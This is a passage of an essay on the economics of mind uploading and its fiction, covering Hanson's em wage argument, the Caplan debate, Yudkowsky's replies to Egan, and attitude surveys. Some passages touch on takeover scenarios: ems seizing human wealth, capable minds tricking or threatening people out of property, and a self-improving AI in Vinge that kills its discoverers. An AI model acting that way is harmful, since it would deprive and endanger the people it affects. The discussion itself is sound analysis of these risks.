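*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) described the trap that Finney later explained to the Extropians' list, in which uploads who would all prefer high wages drive wages down by copying themselves. The article, which is the one with the contract lawyer, appeared in *Extropy* two years before the list's public archive begins. Hanson kept working on the argument and published a book about it, *The Age of Em*, in 2016.

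### From cheap copies to low wages

Hanson's argument depends on computers becoming powerful enough to run a brain before anyone can write an artificial mind that matches a person. In that interval, human labour is still valuable, and most wealth still consists of people's ability to work. Uploading would then make it possible to manufacture workers.

A child needs about twenty years to become a worker, but a copied upload is already an adult with a profession. The number of uploads can therefore grow as fast as factories build computers for them, provided that somebody pays, and Hanson expects lenders to do so. In his simplest case, the original keeps her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy starts with only a debt for its own brain and body, which it repays from its wages. Many uploads might refuse such terms. But if so many accept that they cannot collude to keep wages up, pay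 in their trade falls as it did for the contract lawyers. In trades that no upload has learned, wages don't fall until somebody lends a copy the money to train. Hanson thought janitors would be safe for longer than programmers, because early uploads would lack ordinary bodies.

Hanson concedes that few people today would agree to work for bare upkeep, but he argues that selection would change who the typical worker is. Suppose one upload makes copies only while the wage is above $40,000, and another does so at wages as low as $21,000. Once the wage drops to $30,000, only the second makes copies, and after ten doublings there are 1,024 of her and one of the first. Nearly every upload now thinks a hard life is worth living, though neither of the original two changed her mind. Lenders would speed this up by seeking out capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", because they are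 the most likely to repay.

Selection favors uploads who make a copy only when it will earn more than it costs. An upload who makes copies because she likes the company has more descendants at first, but they own little and lose ground to families that copy only for profit. Hanson therefore expects the survivors to give up comforts that don't raise their output and keep the ones that do, including some leisure. He expects them to have few children, since a child costs far more than a copied adult, and to think of a copy's death much as people now think of a party they were too drunk to remember.

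### An example with prices

The prices in this example are invented. Suppose a computer able to run one upload costs $20,000 a year, including power, cooling and loan repayments, and an ordinary accountant earns $60,000.

| Speed of an upload on that machine | Machine-years for one year's work | Cost of one year's work | Effect on the accountant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 times slower than a person | 17 | $340,000 | None |
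| 3 times slower | 3 | $60,000 | The two cost the same |
| Human speed | 1 | $20,000 | Pay falls towards $20,000 |
| 10 times faster | 0.1 | $2,000 | Pay falls towards $2,000 |

The first row describes *Permutation City*. An employer in a hurry could run seventeen copies at once, each doing three weeks' work, but she would still pay $340,000 for what the accountant does for $60,000. A Copy on an accountant's wage would earn about 18 cents for every dollar it cost to run.

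Running more slowly doesn't reduce the cost of a year's work. Slowed by a factor of 67, Peer needs only about a quarter of a machine, or $5,000 a calendar year, but he takes 67 years to do one year's work, so the total is again about $340,000. No lender would pay for a duplicate on these terms, which is why the novel has poor Copies but no copied workforce.

This result depends on the price of computing. With these figures, uploads would undercut the accountant once the slow machine cost less than about $3,500 a year. If prices halved every two years, they would fall that far in about five years. Egan's world is closer to Hanson's than it looks, and bidders such as the typhoon project help to keep uploads from undercutting human workers by driving up the price of processors.

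Speed alone does not change wages if a faster machine costs proportionately more. A machine that ran an upload at a thousand times human speed for $20 million a year would do a thousand years' work in that time, still at $20,000 per year of work. Hanson makes the same point in a footnote, saying that he means wages per product, not per hour.

The outcome in *Accelerando* requires a different mechanism. In Hanson's model, pay can't stay below the cost of the machine, because uploads who can't cover that cost stop running. But a purpose-built mind that needs a tenth of the hardware, like the one that replaced the paused bookkeeper, does a year's work for $2,000. An upload who needs $20,000 to exist can't earn it, however frugally they live. Uploads are then in the same position as people with bodies, as they are under Stross's Economics 2.0. This outcome requires someone to build a better kind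 of mind, because copying human minds doesn't lead to it, however often it is done.

Hanson was cheerful about the fall in wages because he expected total wealth to rise. Suppose a town of 1,000 people loses $60 million a year in pay, and 100,000 uploads work there at human speed. If each upload earns $20,000 a year and $2,000 of that is profit for its financiers, they collect $200 million a year. A resident who owns a thousandth of the lending firms receives $200,000 a year without working, while one who owned only her skill receives nothing.

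Hanson saw this problem and advised readers to diversify their assets and look for ways to trade part of their future wages for other investments. If politicians felt they had to act, he wanted them to tax uploads and compensate the losers instead of banning copying, though he noted that, counted per copy, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich. He also argued against delaying uploading, because computers would keep getting cheaper, making it easier for copies of the first few dozen uploads to fill almost every job before anyone else entered the market.

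### Uploads who want to die

In a sentence that might have come from Egan, Hanson writes that an upload with no connection to the world would probably "go crazy or attempt suicide", as would most early models that got important details wrong, such as how hormones regulate emotion. He treats both as engineering problems. He thinks an upload with even crude eyes and fingers may find life worth living, and may write novels or do mathematics for money.

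In Egan's novel, the Copies of healthy volunteers all bale out because somebody else still has the life they remember, and better eyes and fingers would not give it back. A fault in the model is an unlikely cause, since the same technology runs the Copies of dying people, most of whom stay.

Even so, bale-outs on this scale wouldn't stop Hanson's economy, which needs only a few uploads who want to go on. A Copy that quits after fifteen minutes of its own time, at a slowdown of 17, uses a little over four hours of machine time, or about $10 at the invented price. Leaving aside the cost of scanning, an investor could lose 999 Copies this way for less than $10,000 and then make a million duplicates of the thousandth. Hanson mentions that someone might speed up selection by using drugs or torture on uploads and rerunning the experiment from an identical starting point. He doesn't recommend this,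 but expects that someone would do it if it worked. Durham's reruns of his earlier Copies are a milder version of the same method.

### Who came first

Egan had his Copy and his theory before Hanson published. Hanson's essay is dated 8 March 1994, and Egan's website gives 1994 for the novel, without a month, but "Dust" had appeared in July 1992, twenty months before the essay. Egan also discussed the novel in an interview with Jeremy Byrne and Jonathan Strahan, saying that it took the idea of a world assembled from dust to its logical conclusion. Internet Infidels' *Greg Egan* dates the interview to January 1993, and AustLit's *Interzone* lists it again in that magazine's July issue.

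That doesn't settle where either man got his economics. Egan added the plot about money when he expanded the story. Hanson had been discussing uploads on the Extropians list for some time before he wrote the essay, but those messages are missing from the public archive. He cites Platt's novel and nothing by Egan, though he could still have read "Dust" in *Asimov's*.

The works' contents are better evidence than their dates of whether either writer borrowed from the other. "Dust" is about experiments on one man, and a reader would not learn from it that copying lowers wages. The novel and the essay share only one economic question, whether uploads can earn enough to support themselves. They give opposite answers, so neither writer took his answer from the other.

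Hanson's essay also shows that an Extropian could have learned to fear low wages and selection among copies without reading a novel. Vinge may even have learned from Hanson. He commented on a draft of the essay nine years before publishing "The Cookie Monster", whose exam markers and analysts are the characters in this fiction most like Hanson's copied workers. But Vinge had been writing about superhuman minds since the 1980s and could have come up with these characters himself.

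### *The Age of Em*

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) calls uploads "ems", short for emulations. He predicts that almost all wages will fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities by the time people have scanned 1,000 competing workers and found 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds. He expects most wages to go to the thousand most productive families of copies. He also expects "spurs", copies that start at the beginning of a working day and end or retire at the end of it, to do most of the work.

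With a $20,000 machine, a factor of four would allow $80,000, more than the accountant earned to begin with. Peter McCluskey asked for a more precise figure in his review on Bayesian Investor, *The Age of Em* (2016), and a commenter there, apparently Hanson, guessed that 10 per cent above subsistence is typical, or $22,000 in the example. Other reviewers doubted that wages would fall so far. Hanson reports in *Age of Em Criticism* that Neerav Kingsland suggested copying oneself might become taboo, like teenage pregnancy. Hanson answered that for most of history taboos on having children had not kept wages high. His reply is fair, and it is stronger for ems than for peasants, since one family that ignores the taboo can supply a whole trade with workers in weeks.

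Hanson's em who can no longer compete can retire at a thousandth of human speed for $20 a year at the invented price, and a very small investment would pay for it. A retired em runs slowly to avoid destitution, whereas Egan's Peer does so because he is poor. Both depend on an outside world that changes too fast for them to follow. Hanson expects the age of em to last a year or two, which this retiree would experience as nine to eighteen hours.

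### Caplan's objections

The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, published ten objections in June 2016. Several concern Hanson's language, but others concern his argument.

Hanson uses a doubling time of one month for the em economy, which comes to a 4,096-fold expansion in a year. Caplan would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's present growth rate, because zoning, regulation and shortages of natural resources would get in the way. Hanson replies in *Caplan on Age of Em* that farming and industry each brought a huge jump in growth despite similar obstacles. Two earlier jumps are weak evidence for the size of a third, and Caplan has the stronger argument here. But wages fall whenever lenders can finance willing copies for less than people earn, even if the economy takes ten years to double.

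Caplan also doubted that humans would keep their wealth. He estimated that if each generation of ems has a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing it, the chance in one human year is about 40 per cent. That assumes about a hundred generations of ems a year. If ems run a thousand times faster than humans and a generation lasts 25 subjective years, there would be forty, and the chance would be about 18 per cent, which is still alarming. Hanson said that he had offered only a reasonable hope and could give few guarantees. Baum (2017), in *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, thought even that hope too optimistic, since such capable minds could trick or threaten people out of their property. Baum also quotes the forecast in Hanson's book that humans who own no part of the em economy are "likely to starve". In 1994 Hanson had stressed that almost everyone could gain.

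The longest argument was about slavery. Caplan asked why employers who can choose whom to copy wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who never complain, and threaten them with pain. In July, Caplan (2016) predicted that a large majority of ems would be "effectively slaves with little human personality", because neither most people nor the law would see them as human. He added in a further post that docile slaves are more profitable.

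In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson surveyed the economic literature and found that threats of pain suit simple, closely watched work such as picking cotton. Complex jobs need initiative, and slaves who did them often kept some of their earnings. The historical part of this survey is shaky. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, Hansen (2016) called it too quick and some of its statements simply wrong, and he discussed the passage on how common slaves had been, among others. Hanson's better argument comes from his own model. If a free em earns $22,000 and its machine costs $20,000, an owner who pays it nothing gains at most $2,000 a year, and has to pay for supervision out of that.

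Hanson's sums cover only the saving on wages, so they give no reason to spare an em whom somebody wants to torture, or one who knows a secret. Hanson also argues that the first scans will destroy the brain, so the first ems must be volunteers who expect decent treatment, unless somebody has killed them, as happens to Platt's FBI agent. Vinge's Professor Reich avoids the need for volunteers by scanning people who think they are taking a recruitment test. Hanson admits that, where slavery is legal, copies of a single productive slave could fill every job that suits slaves.

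To test how much of the book depended on this dispute, Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages. In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan chose the pages with a random number generator. Hanson's *Caplan Debate Status* reports that Caplan judged 80 per cent of the claims wrong. Hanson counted only 63 per cent from the same notes and attributed half of those to Caplan's belief that ems would be like robots. Neither figure measures the book's accuracy, since nobody can yet observe an em.

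### Editing the workers

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, in *Book Review*, compared Hanson's book with *Accelerando*. He vividly remembered Stross's Vile Offspring but had not understood how their economy worked, and he felt that Hanson had explained it. Hanson's ems, unlike the Offspring, are recognisably human, but Alexander doubted that they would stay human for long. He drew on the writer Nick Land's idea of an "Ascended Economy", in which automated companies trade only with one another and serve no human purpose, and he saw Hanson's world as an early stage of it. Employers could give ems something like a permanent stimulant without side effects, or take control of the part of the brain that produces pleasure, until the workers had no thoughts about anything but the task and wanted none.

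In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that breaks, wandering thoughts, friendship and love help people work, so competition would preserve much of them. He noted that Alexander writes long essays on top of a demanding full-time job, which makes him the sort of person an em economy would copy as he is. But Hanson's evidence comes from unedited brains. Tired workers do better after a break, but that doesn't show whether an employer who could delete tiredness would still allow one. The underlying disagreement between the two men is about how much of a mind can be altered before it stops being useful. Hanson assumes that only small tweaks will work while the brain remains poorly understood, and his ems stay human for as long as that is true.

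### Sandberg's review

Anders Sandberg, who had praised *Diaspora* to the Extropians in 1997, called Hanson's book the first thorough treatment of what uploading would mean for a society. Sandberg was a keen reader of Egan, so this suggests that he had not found such a treatment in the novels. In his *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em*, he compared the book to a science fiction writer's first novel, such as Egan's *Quarantine*, full of ideas the author has been saving up. He predicted that later fiction about uploading would have to define itself partly in relation to Hanson's scenario.

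Sandberg's main complaint was that Hanson had done too little to show that anyone could emulate a brain. Hanson mentions the complaint, and Sandberg's own work on the subject, in his round-up of reviews, but doesn't answer it. Sandberg still thought the central economic argument would hold if uploading never happened. He called capital that can be copied and put to work "economic plutonium", whether it is an em or an artificial mind. This point matters more now than in 2016, because artificial intelligence has advanced quickly and nobody has uploaded a person.

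Despite his objections, Caplan praised the book as a new genre, "hard social science fiction". The political scientist Henry Farrell, writing in Washington Monthly, went further and saw little difference between Hanson's work and good science fiction. He thought Hanson gave markets priority because he is an economist, and recommended Hannu Rajaniemi's novels as a corrective. In these novels, the techniques that produce emulated minds are also used to reshape and break them, creating a vast hierarchy of exploitation. Hanson's prediction of low wages depends on copies being able to refuse work that pays too little, which Rajaniemi's copies cannot do.

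## Later essays that answer or cite the novels

In December 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had once told the Extropians that *Permutation City* was required reading, set out to correct its author, Greg Egan. His essay *Complex Novelty* opens with the novel's passage about Peer and the table legs, which he found "utterly horrifying". The essay belongs to Fun Theory, a series on what could make a very long life worth living, and he said readers could think of the whole series as "my reply to Greg Egan".

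Few writers acknowledge a novel this plainly. Such an acknowledgment is better evidence of influence than a borrowed example, and a borrowed example is better evidence than a resemblance.

### Running out of things to learn

Yudkowsky objects that Peer has altered himself to be fascinated by carving table legs, when he might as well have picked noughts and crosses, or lying on a pillow in permanent ecstasy. He also objects that Peer learns nothing from the 162,329th leg that he hadn't learned from earlier ones. Yudkowsky writes that a mind changing so little scarcely experiences time.

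Most of the essay is about whether a long-lived mind has to end up like this. Someone new to the Rubik's Cube can learn a good deal from the first one, such as how to combine turns into a move that swaps a few pieces and leaves the rest alone, or why some positions are impossible to reach. A second cube teaches less. Learning is enjoyable, but it uses up the supply of things left to learn, and a smarter mind uses it up faster. This seems to imply that a mind could enjoy eternity only by becoming stupid enough to find every table leg a new challenge.

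Yudkowsky answers that learning also adds to the supply of enjoyable problems. A chimpanzee gets nothing from a Rubik's Cube, whereas a person who has solved one will find it easier to invent group theory. Enjoyable problems lie between the trivial and the impossible, and as a mind learns, or acquires a bigger brain, some become trivial while others come within reach. He thinks the supply could grow quite slowly and still be ample. If a mind of size N could represent 2ᴺ problems but would enjoy only N² of them, it would enjoy 400 out of about a million at size 20, and 1,600 out of about a trillion at size 40. The enjoyable share is far smaller at size 40, but there are four times as many problems to enjoy. A mind that keeps growing therefore need never run out, though one that stays at size 20 eventually will. On Earth, Peer couldn't have kept growing, because a larger mind costs more to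 run and he could barely afford the one he had.

The argument also requires a continuing supply of deep new ideas. Yudkowsky cited the Busy Beaver problem, which asks for the maximum number of steps a simple computer with at most N internal states can run before it stops. He gave the answers for one to four states as 1, 6, 21 and 107, and the answer for five was then believed to be 47,176,870. No single program can compute the whole series. If one could, we could tell whether any given machine ever stops by running it for the maximum number of steps, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine this. Yudkowsky considered this suggestive but not conclusive evidence that larger machines keep doing things that nobody could have summarised in advance. He admitted that some people might not want to spend eternity on slightly larger machines.

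One commenter raised a problem specific to uploads. If they can copy insights directly from one mind to another, an idea is new only the first time anybody has it. A million uploads who share what they know can discover only once why a cube won't come out, whereas a million people could each discover it for themselves. The uploads could agree not to share, but the commenter thought that learning something the slow way when a quick way is available would be no real victory. Solving another arbitrary mathematical problem would then look no more worthwhile than making another table leg.

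Another commenter thought Yudkowsky had misunderstood the scene by writing as though Peer had exhausted everything else and had only carpentry left. In the novel, the exoself picks Peer's pursuits at random, and table legs happen to come after sixty-seven years of brain science and three hundred comic operas. The commenter is right about the text. Yudkowsky also notes that Egan seems to think humans can understand anything understandable, in which case Peer had plenty of mathematics left. A larger supply of novelty therefore wouldn't rescue Peer, because his exoself could still assign him table legs and he would still love them.

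A commenter whose screen name came from the lines that horrified Yudkowsky defended Peer. The commenter pointed out that Peer thinks an exact repetition of an experience is worthless, and believes he has unlimited time. Choosing at random will then eventually take him through every pleasure open to him, so it doesn't matter if table legs come before something better. But a mind that fits in a fixed amount of memory has a limited number of possible states. After it has been through them all, everything it does is a repetition, and worthless by Peer's own standard. To avoid this he would have to keep growing, as Yudkowsky recommends. The commenter did not share Peer's view of repetition but still found his philosophy very close to their own.

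Others just liked carpentry. One knew a mathematics professor who had made many bows and still enjoyed making them. Another asked why Yudkowsky, who could imagine carving one table leg, wouldn't carve four and make a table.

### The value of being bored

A commenter named ShardPhoenix asked why anyone who never got bored would need fun at all. This is a good question because Peer has arranged never to be bored, and more things to learn would mean nothing to him. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom*, which followed in January 2009, came closer to an answer. It listed boredom, sympathy and consciousness as human qualities so important that losing any one would remove most of the future's value.

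Yudkowsky argued that a capable mind can do without boredom. A machine that wanted only to make paperclips would spend some time looking for the best method and then use it forever. People evolved boredom because it made them explore, but they now want some novelty for its own sake. An upload could therefore delete its boredom, remain just as competent, and never miss it. Moravec's upload began its long drift by editing itself to delay boredom, which seemed sensible at the time. Yudkowsky's essay gives a reason to hesitate before that first edit. It doesn't name Egan, but it builds on the account of novelty in *Complex Novelty*, where Yudkowsky replied to Peer.

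A commenter, apparently Hanson, asked whether this was the human idea of boredom or only Yudkowsky's. The commenter wrote that plenty of people are happy to keep winning the same way year after year, and want novelty mainly as a sign of status. If so, Peer has an extreme form of a common taste, and Hanson's ems, who do much the same work every day, might not give up anything they valued.

Yudkowsky's acknowledgement shows that Egan gave him something to argue against, but it is weaker evidence that Egan gave him the fear. In 1997 he quoted Peer to the Extropians with delight, and eleven years later the same character horrified him. The two passages are different, though, and his view of each may never have changed. He also promised that the series would explain what was wrong with the Culture, the rich and easy-going civilisation of Iain M. Banks's novels, so he might have written much of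 it without Egan.

The horror did not put him off uploading either. He objected that Egan's uploads stay at human-level intelligence, and wanted them to go further. But he worried that such a dismal picture would discourage people, and was not surprised that so few sign up to be frozen at death if even science fiction writers can imagine nothing better.

### Is anything beyond human understanding?

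Yudkowsky also borrowed from *Permutation City* for a story, "The Finale of the Ultimate Meta Mega Crossover", which combines Egan's world with Vernor Vinge's. *‘Sci-Fi’ directory*, an index on the essayist Gwern's website, dates the story to 2009. One of Vinge's characters is sure that anyone climbing out of one simulation into another must reach the real world in a finite number of steps. At least one reader preferred Yudkowsky's explanation of how *Permutation City* ends to Egan's own. Like the Extropians before him, Yudkowsky used the novel to think about what makes a world real. His story is affectionate towards the novel but has little to do with the dangers of being software.

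His passing remark about what Egan believes led to a longer argument in May 2011, when the LessWrong member XiXiDu wrote *greg egan and the incomprehensible*. Egan had said in an interview that his 1988 Amiga could be programmed to do any calculation his 2008 iMac could, though more slowly, and he suspected that minds are alike in the same way. He thought humans are already "on an equal footing with any other being who has mastered abstract reasoning".

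XiXiDu leaned toward Egan's view. The jump from chimpanzees to humans may be an exception, since eyes and echolocation seem to have evolved gradually, and one such jump is a poor reason to expect another. Greater speed, better memory, an earlier insight or luck can also make equal minds look unequal. XiXiDu accepted that superhuman artificial intelligence was possible and that making it safe mattered, but doubted that its thoughts would be impossible for us to understand in principle.

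Most of the objections were about that phrase. One commenter imagined filling notebooks for many times the life of the universe until they contained something like an understanding, and called it disingenuous to say that a person could therefore understand it. Another had just finished *Diaspora* and realised that all the Egan they had read rests on the assumption that minds can be worse than ours or different, but never better in kind. This reader thought it would be something of a miracle if the highest level of general intelligence were exactly the level at which apes could take up farming.

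The coincidence is less odd than it sounds. If farming civilisations and mathematics both depend on handling symbols reliably, a species would become capable of both at about the same time. But the commenter with the notebooks makes the stronger practical argument. Knowing that she could eventually understand it doesn't help a flesher in Atlanta who has four days to follow what a citizen worked out in nearly nine years.

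Egan's assumption that minds are equal explains why his uploads are never displaced by a better kind of mind, as people are in *Accelerando*. A reader who absorbed it from *Diaspora* would have one less reason to fear artificial minds built from scratch. The commenter noticed the assumption and rejected it, so the novel served that reader as an example of a mistake. Another LessWrong member had supposed that Egan made minds equal for the sake of the story, and was disappointed to find that he believed it. This member credited *Permutation City* with a first introduction to transhumanist ideas, but not with a warning about them.

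Some claims of influence come from third parties. In a LessWrong discussion of the satire in *Zendegi*, one commenter guessed that Egan's earlier novels had helped inspire the founders of the Singularity Institute, and that he had therefore helped create the target of his own satire. Another didn't see how, since those novels seemed to them to contain no artificial intelligence. Yudkowsky's remark that *Diaspora* affected his thinking about the Singularity is better evidence than either comment, because he was describing his own thinking.

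Some academic work also resembles the novels. Nick Bostrom's warning about competition in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004) is close to what Sirhan says about Economics 2.0, but Bostrom need not have taken the idea from Stross, because Hanson had described similar pressures on uploads in 1994. Anders Sandberg had told the Extropians how much he enjoyed Egan, but the technical roadmap for brain emulation that he wrote with Bostrom in 2008 need not have drawn on Egan's fiction either, because Moravec had already discussed scanning brains and the computing power needed to emulate them.

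### *Accelerando* as a forecast

*Accelerando as a "Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff" Story*, a recent LessWrong essay, depends on its novel much more openly. "Takeoff" is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The essayist had noticed that people who expect a slow takeoff tend to picture only the early years. Many of them hope that no single machine or company will dominate, that defensive technology will keep pace with attack, and that something like an ordinary economy will carry on. The essayist thinks this outcome unlikely but wanted somebody to work the idea through to the end, and decided that Stross more or less had.

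Most of the essay consists of the news bulletins that Stross scattered through the book. In outline they run as follows:

| Decade of the century | What has changed | What has become of people |
|---|---|---|
| Eve of the third | Factories make most of the planet's thinking power | Population growth has stalled in poorer countries |
| Fourth | Processors have ten thousand times the combined power of human brains | Nearly nine billion, a few of them near Jupiter |
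| Fifth | Machines have taken Mercury apart | About ten billion, eight in ten of whom have joined the new society |
| Sixth | Self-aware corporations push humans aside | Hundreds of millions have uploaded; billions refuse |
| Eighth | Economics 2.0 has replaced capitalism | About eleven billion, and no longer the best thinkers |
| Ninth | The Vile Offspring may soon recycle the Earth | Six billion or sixty billion, depending on whether copies and simulations count |

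The essayist is generous in calling this "reasonably nice", and does so only by comparison with outcomes in which nobody survives. The fifth decade also includes a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, though satellites stop most of the missiles.

The essayist liked that Stross had no political outcome to promote, but noted that he did want a story people could follow. That second bias affects whether humans survive in the novel, which is what the essayist wanted to know about. A novelist who needs human characters in the last chapter has to keep some humans alive, so their survival is the least informative part of the book. The essayist found it implausible anyway, because a single greedy mind willing to seize all the matter within reach could wipe out people living around a dim star. The essayist also complained that Stross ignores Hanson's argument that once no unclaimed matter is left,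 population can catch up with resources and most minds go back to living at subsistence. The essayist used economic theory to correct the novel, which suggests that the novel illustrated the essayist's beliefs and was not their source.

The dates deserve even less trust. The essayist judged that the technology of the first chapter, which Stross set around 2010, only just exists now and might be common in one to eight years. The later dates also depend on how much computing power a brain has. In the fourth decade, Stross has about nine billion people supplying 10²⁸ million instructions per second, or roughly a trillion trillion each. Moravec's figure was ten trillion, a hundred billion times lower. At one doubling every fourteen months, the rate at which processors multiply in the third chapter, the gap between the two estimates equals about 43 years of growth.

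Stross objected in the comments, as he did on Hacker News, that the book isn't optimistic. He added that its narrator is Aineko, who is running the survivors as simulations. The essayist had missed this, or forgotten it. Stross also resisted applying the novel to the present, calling current artificial intelligence a hype bubble that he was pretty certain would burst within months. The essayist agreed about the bubble but pointed out that the internet had survived the dot-com crash.

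Other readers argued about why the Vile Offspring stay at home. One recalled that such fast traders have to stay close together, and that the economy would change a billion times before a probe reached another star. But the same reader suggested that a trader who cares only about the next moment might still buy a claim on a distant star if she could sell it a moment later to somebody who expected to do the same, and so on until the probe arrived. Today's price would then reflect the star's value.

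This works only if the chain is extremely reliable. With a billion sales, even a one-in-a-million chance of failure at each would make it almost certain that the chain broke before the probe arrived. The essayist's own objection is harder to answer. Some minds would surely rather rule a poor system of their own than live in the slums of a rich one, and they would go without any market incentive.

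One commenter blamed such fiction, in part, for the "near-messianic believers" of the 2000s, who had read warnings and wanted to build the things described in them. The commenter also suspected that this was why Stross stopped writing books like *Accelerando*. Stross's dislike of the movement is consistent with this, but the commenter didn't name anyone the novel had converted.

The most useful reply compared *Accelerando* with Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep*. In Stross's novel, superintelligence arrives after decades of building, when machines made from the inner planets provide enough computing power for it. In Vinge's, explorers who think they are being careful wake a program in an ancient archive, which makes itself superintelligent and kills them. Readers guided by Stross will expect to see the danger coming for most of a lifetime, while those guided by Vinge will expect almost no warning.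 Both authors chose the mechanism that suited their plot, so judging which is more likely requires looking at how real systems improve.

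## Surveys, experiments and the case against learning from stories

Psychologists have asked whether people who like science fiction judge uploading differently from people who don't. This is a simpler question than how many readers were converted by novels like *Accelerando*, which comments and essays can't establish.

### Who approves of uploading

In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues (2018) had 952 people in four studies read a short story modelled on Moravec's surgery. A scientist takes in tiny machines that replace his brain cells one at a time and copy each cell's workings to a computer. His body goes limp and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants then rated his actions on seven-point scales, including whether they were irresponsible or should be illegal. They had already answered twelve questions about science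 fiction, including whether they considered themselves major consumers of it.

The last column of the table shows how much approval differed with a one-point difference on the science fiction scale, after the researchers adjusted for other factors such as moral attitudes.

| Study | Participants | What the researchers varied | Extra approval per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 268 Americans online | Nothing | 0.10 |
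| Study 1 | 160 people at a Finnish library | Whether the mind went into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain | 0.24 |
| Study 2 | 221 people at the same library | Whether the scientist's heart stopped, and whether the story described his feelings afterwards | 0.29 |
| Study 3 | 303 Finnish students online | Nothing | 0.21 |

On these figures, two people at opposite ends of the science fiction scale, six points apart, would differ in approval by about 0.6 points in the American pilot and 1.7 in the second library study. These are sizeable differences on a seven-point scale, but all the measured factors together explained at most about a third of the variation in approval, and 9 per cent among the students.

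The researchers suggest that people who grow up with books and films about transferred minds become more accepting of the idea. But people who already accept the idea could be drawn to such stories, or an interest in new technology might lead people to like both uploading and science fiction. The scale doesn't separate exposure to science fiction from liking it, since one of its statements is that science fiction is an interesting topic. Participants also answered these questions before they read about the scientist, which may have encouraged science fiction fans to respond as fans.

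Even so, the result is weak evidence against the idea that science fiction as a whole puts people off uploading. If it did, its fans should disapprove of uploading more than other people do, but in all four samples they disapproved less. We can't learn much from it about Egan or Stross, because Laakasuo and colleagues didn't ask about any particular author, and many of the fans may never have heard of either.

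Their story also leaves out nearly everything that goes wrong in the novels. Nobody duplicates the scientist, edits him or charges him for processor time. They chose a procedure that destroys the brain, partly to avoid the puzzle of several people with one identity. A reader of *Permutation City* could find the scientist blameless and still refuse to be scanned, and that reader's answers to the questionnaire would count as approval.

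The second library study came closest to testing whether a passage of fiction changes a reader's mind. The researchers randomly assigned readers to versions with or without a description of how the scientist felt after the transfer, and the description had no detectable effect on approval. But only about 110 people read each version, so the study could easily have missed a small effect, and a short text is a poor substitute for a novel. To test *Permutation City*, researchers would have to assign it to some readers and an unrelated novel to others, then ask them all months later whether they would agree to a scan.

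People who care about moral purity disapproved of uploading more in every study, as did people who are easily disgusted by sexual matters in the two studies that report a result for it. Because many visible advocates of uploading belong to LessWrong, the researchers tested whether people who like careful reasoning were more likely to approve. They were, but the link disappeared when the researchers controlled for concern about purity. The researchers didn't survey LessWrong members.

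The paper reports that people who condemn suicide approve more of uploading, and infers that they see it as a way to prolong life. But it describes high scores on its suicide scale as meaning acceptance of suicide, which would reverse the finding. If this were clearer, the finding would be relevant to the Copies who bale out.

A later study, *The dark path to eternal life* (Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues, 2021), found that people who approved of uploading tended to be more Machiavellian, meaning readier to manipulate others. The abstract connects this with a worry among AI safety researchers that antisocial people might be the keenest to adopt uploading. Sullivan drew a similar warning from *The Cassini Division* when he told the Extropians that the novel's fast minds were dangerous because selfish people had founded them. The study gives that warning some support, though approving of a stranger's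 upload is different from wanting to be uploaded. Kaj Sotala, who had earlier raised the same worry, supplied the first version of the upload story.

*Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, a study of 1,007 people, found the least approval of mind uploading among those who believe in a soul or an afterlife and also feel strongly that their lives matter. The Catholics in *Altered Carbon*, who refuse to be revived, would fit this group. Here too the researchers measured attitudes only once, and didn't track whether they changed.

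### Yudkowsky's objection

Even if a novel changed its readers' beliefs, it might have changed them for the worse. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) argued that people should not treat stories as evidence about the future at all. According to LessWrong's *generalization from fictional evidence*, he had used that phrase in a talk in 2003.

His first argument is that a good story and a good forecast have different requirements. He quotes Bostrom's remark that nobody makes films in which humanity goes extinct without warning, although that may be much more probable than a successful defence against robot warriors. His second is that a novelist can't write "I don't know". A forecaster can put 30 per cent on one outcome and 20 on another, but a novelist has to choose one and describe it in detail. Readers then remember all those details under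 a single title, as if they were one idea. If a novel's future depends on ten independent details, each 80 per cent likely, the chance that all ten hold is about 11 per cent.

Yudkowsky also thinks stories make people start discussions in the wrong place. One bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities. If a future as specific as *The Matrix* takes a hundred bits to pick out, then ninety-eight bits would narrow the field to four candidates. Someone who opens a discussion by asking whether *The Matrix* will come true is arguing about the last two bits without having the first ninety-eight.

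Yudkowsky admits making the mistake himself. In a discussion of superhuman intelligence, somebody cited Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime*, where the most technologically advanced traveller, Tunç Blumenthal, doesn't seem all that powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was defending the abilities of a fictional character. He could fairly say that Vinge chose to write Tunç that way, perhaps but not necessarily as a forecast. Ten years earlier, he had recommended *Quarantine* to the Extropians for its lesson about controlling powerful minds. By the standard of his essay, the novel could suggest that lesson without being evidence for it.

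Stories about uploading show several distortions of this kind. In "The Cookie Monster", Professor Reich's workers find out what he has done to them. A more careful employer would leave them no way to find out, and they would answer e-mails contentedly for twelve centuries. That would be worse for the workers, but a novelist couldn't make a story of it. Stross also needed some of his characters to survive, and Egan, as Sandberg remarked, had to keep his characters recognisably human.

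Some of these distortions exaggerate the danger and others understate it. Stories exaggerate cruelty because they need a villain. But they understate how well a cruel scheme might work because they need a discovery, and they understate how far values could drift because they need recognisable minds. A reader therefore can't correct for these distortions by discounting every danger a little. Yudkowsky goes further, arguing that correcting for known distortions is never enough because a story isn't an attempt at analysis.

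### Insight and checking

In *The Economics of Science Fiction*, Hanson values the subject matter of stories more than their conclusions. He observes that academics hardly discuss the more distant future, because it is hard to be rigorous about it and they don't want colleagues to mistake them for wishful thinkers. Most of the discussion therefore takes place in and around hard science fiction, among people who carefully work out the engineering of starships and virtual reality. Few of them know any social science, so they combine reasonable physics with "laughable economic assumptions". Economists, by contrast, ignore particular technologies when they look more than a few years ahead, and assume that the economy will go on working much as it does now.

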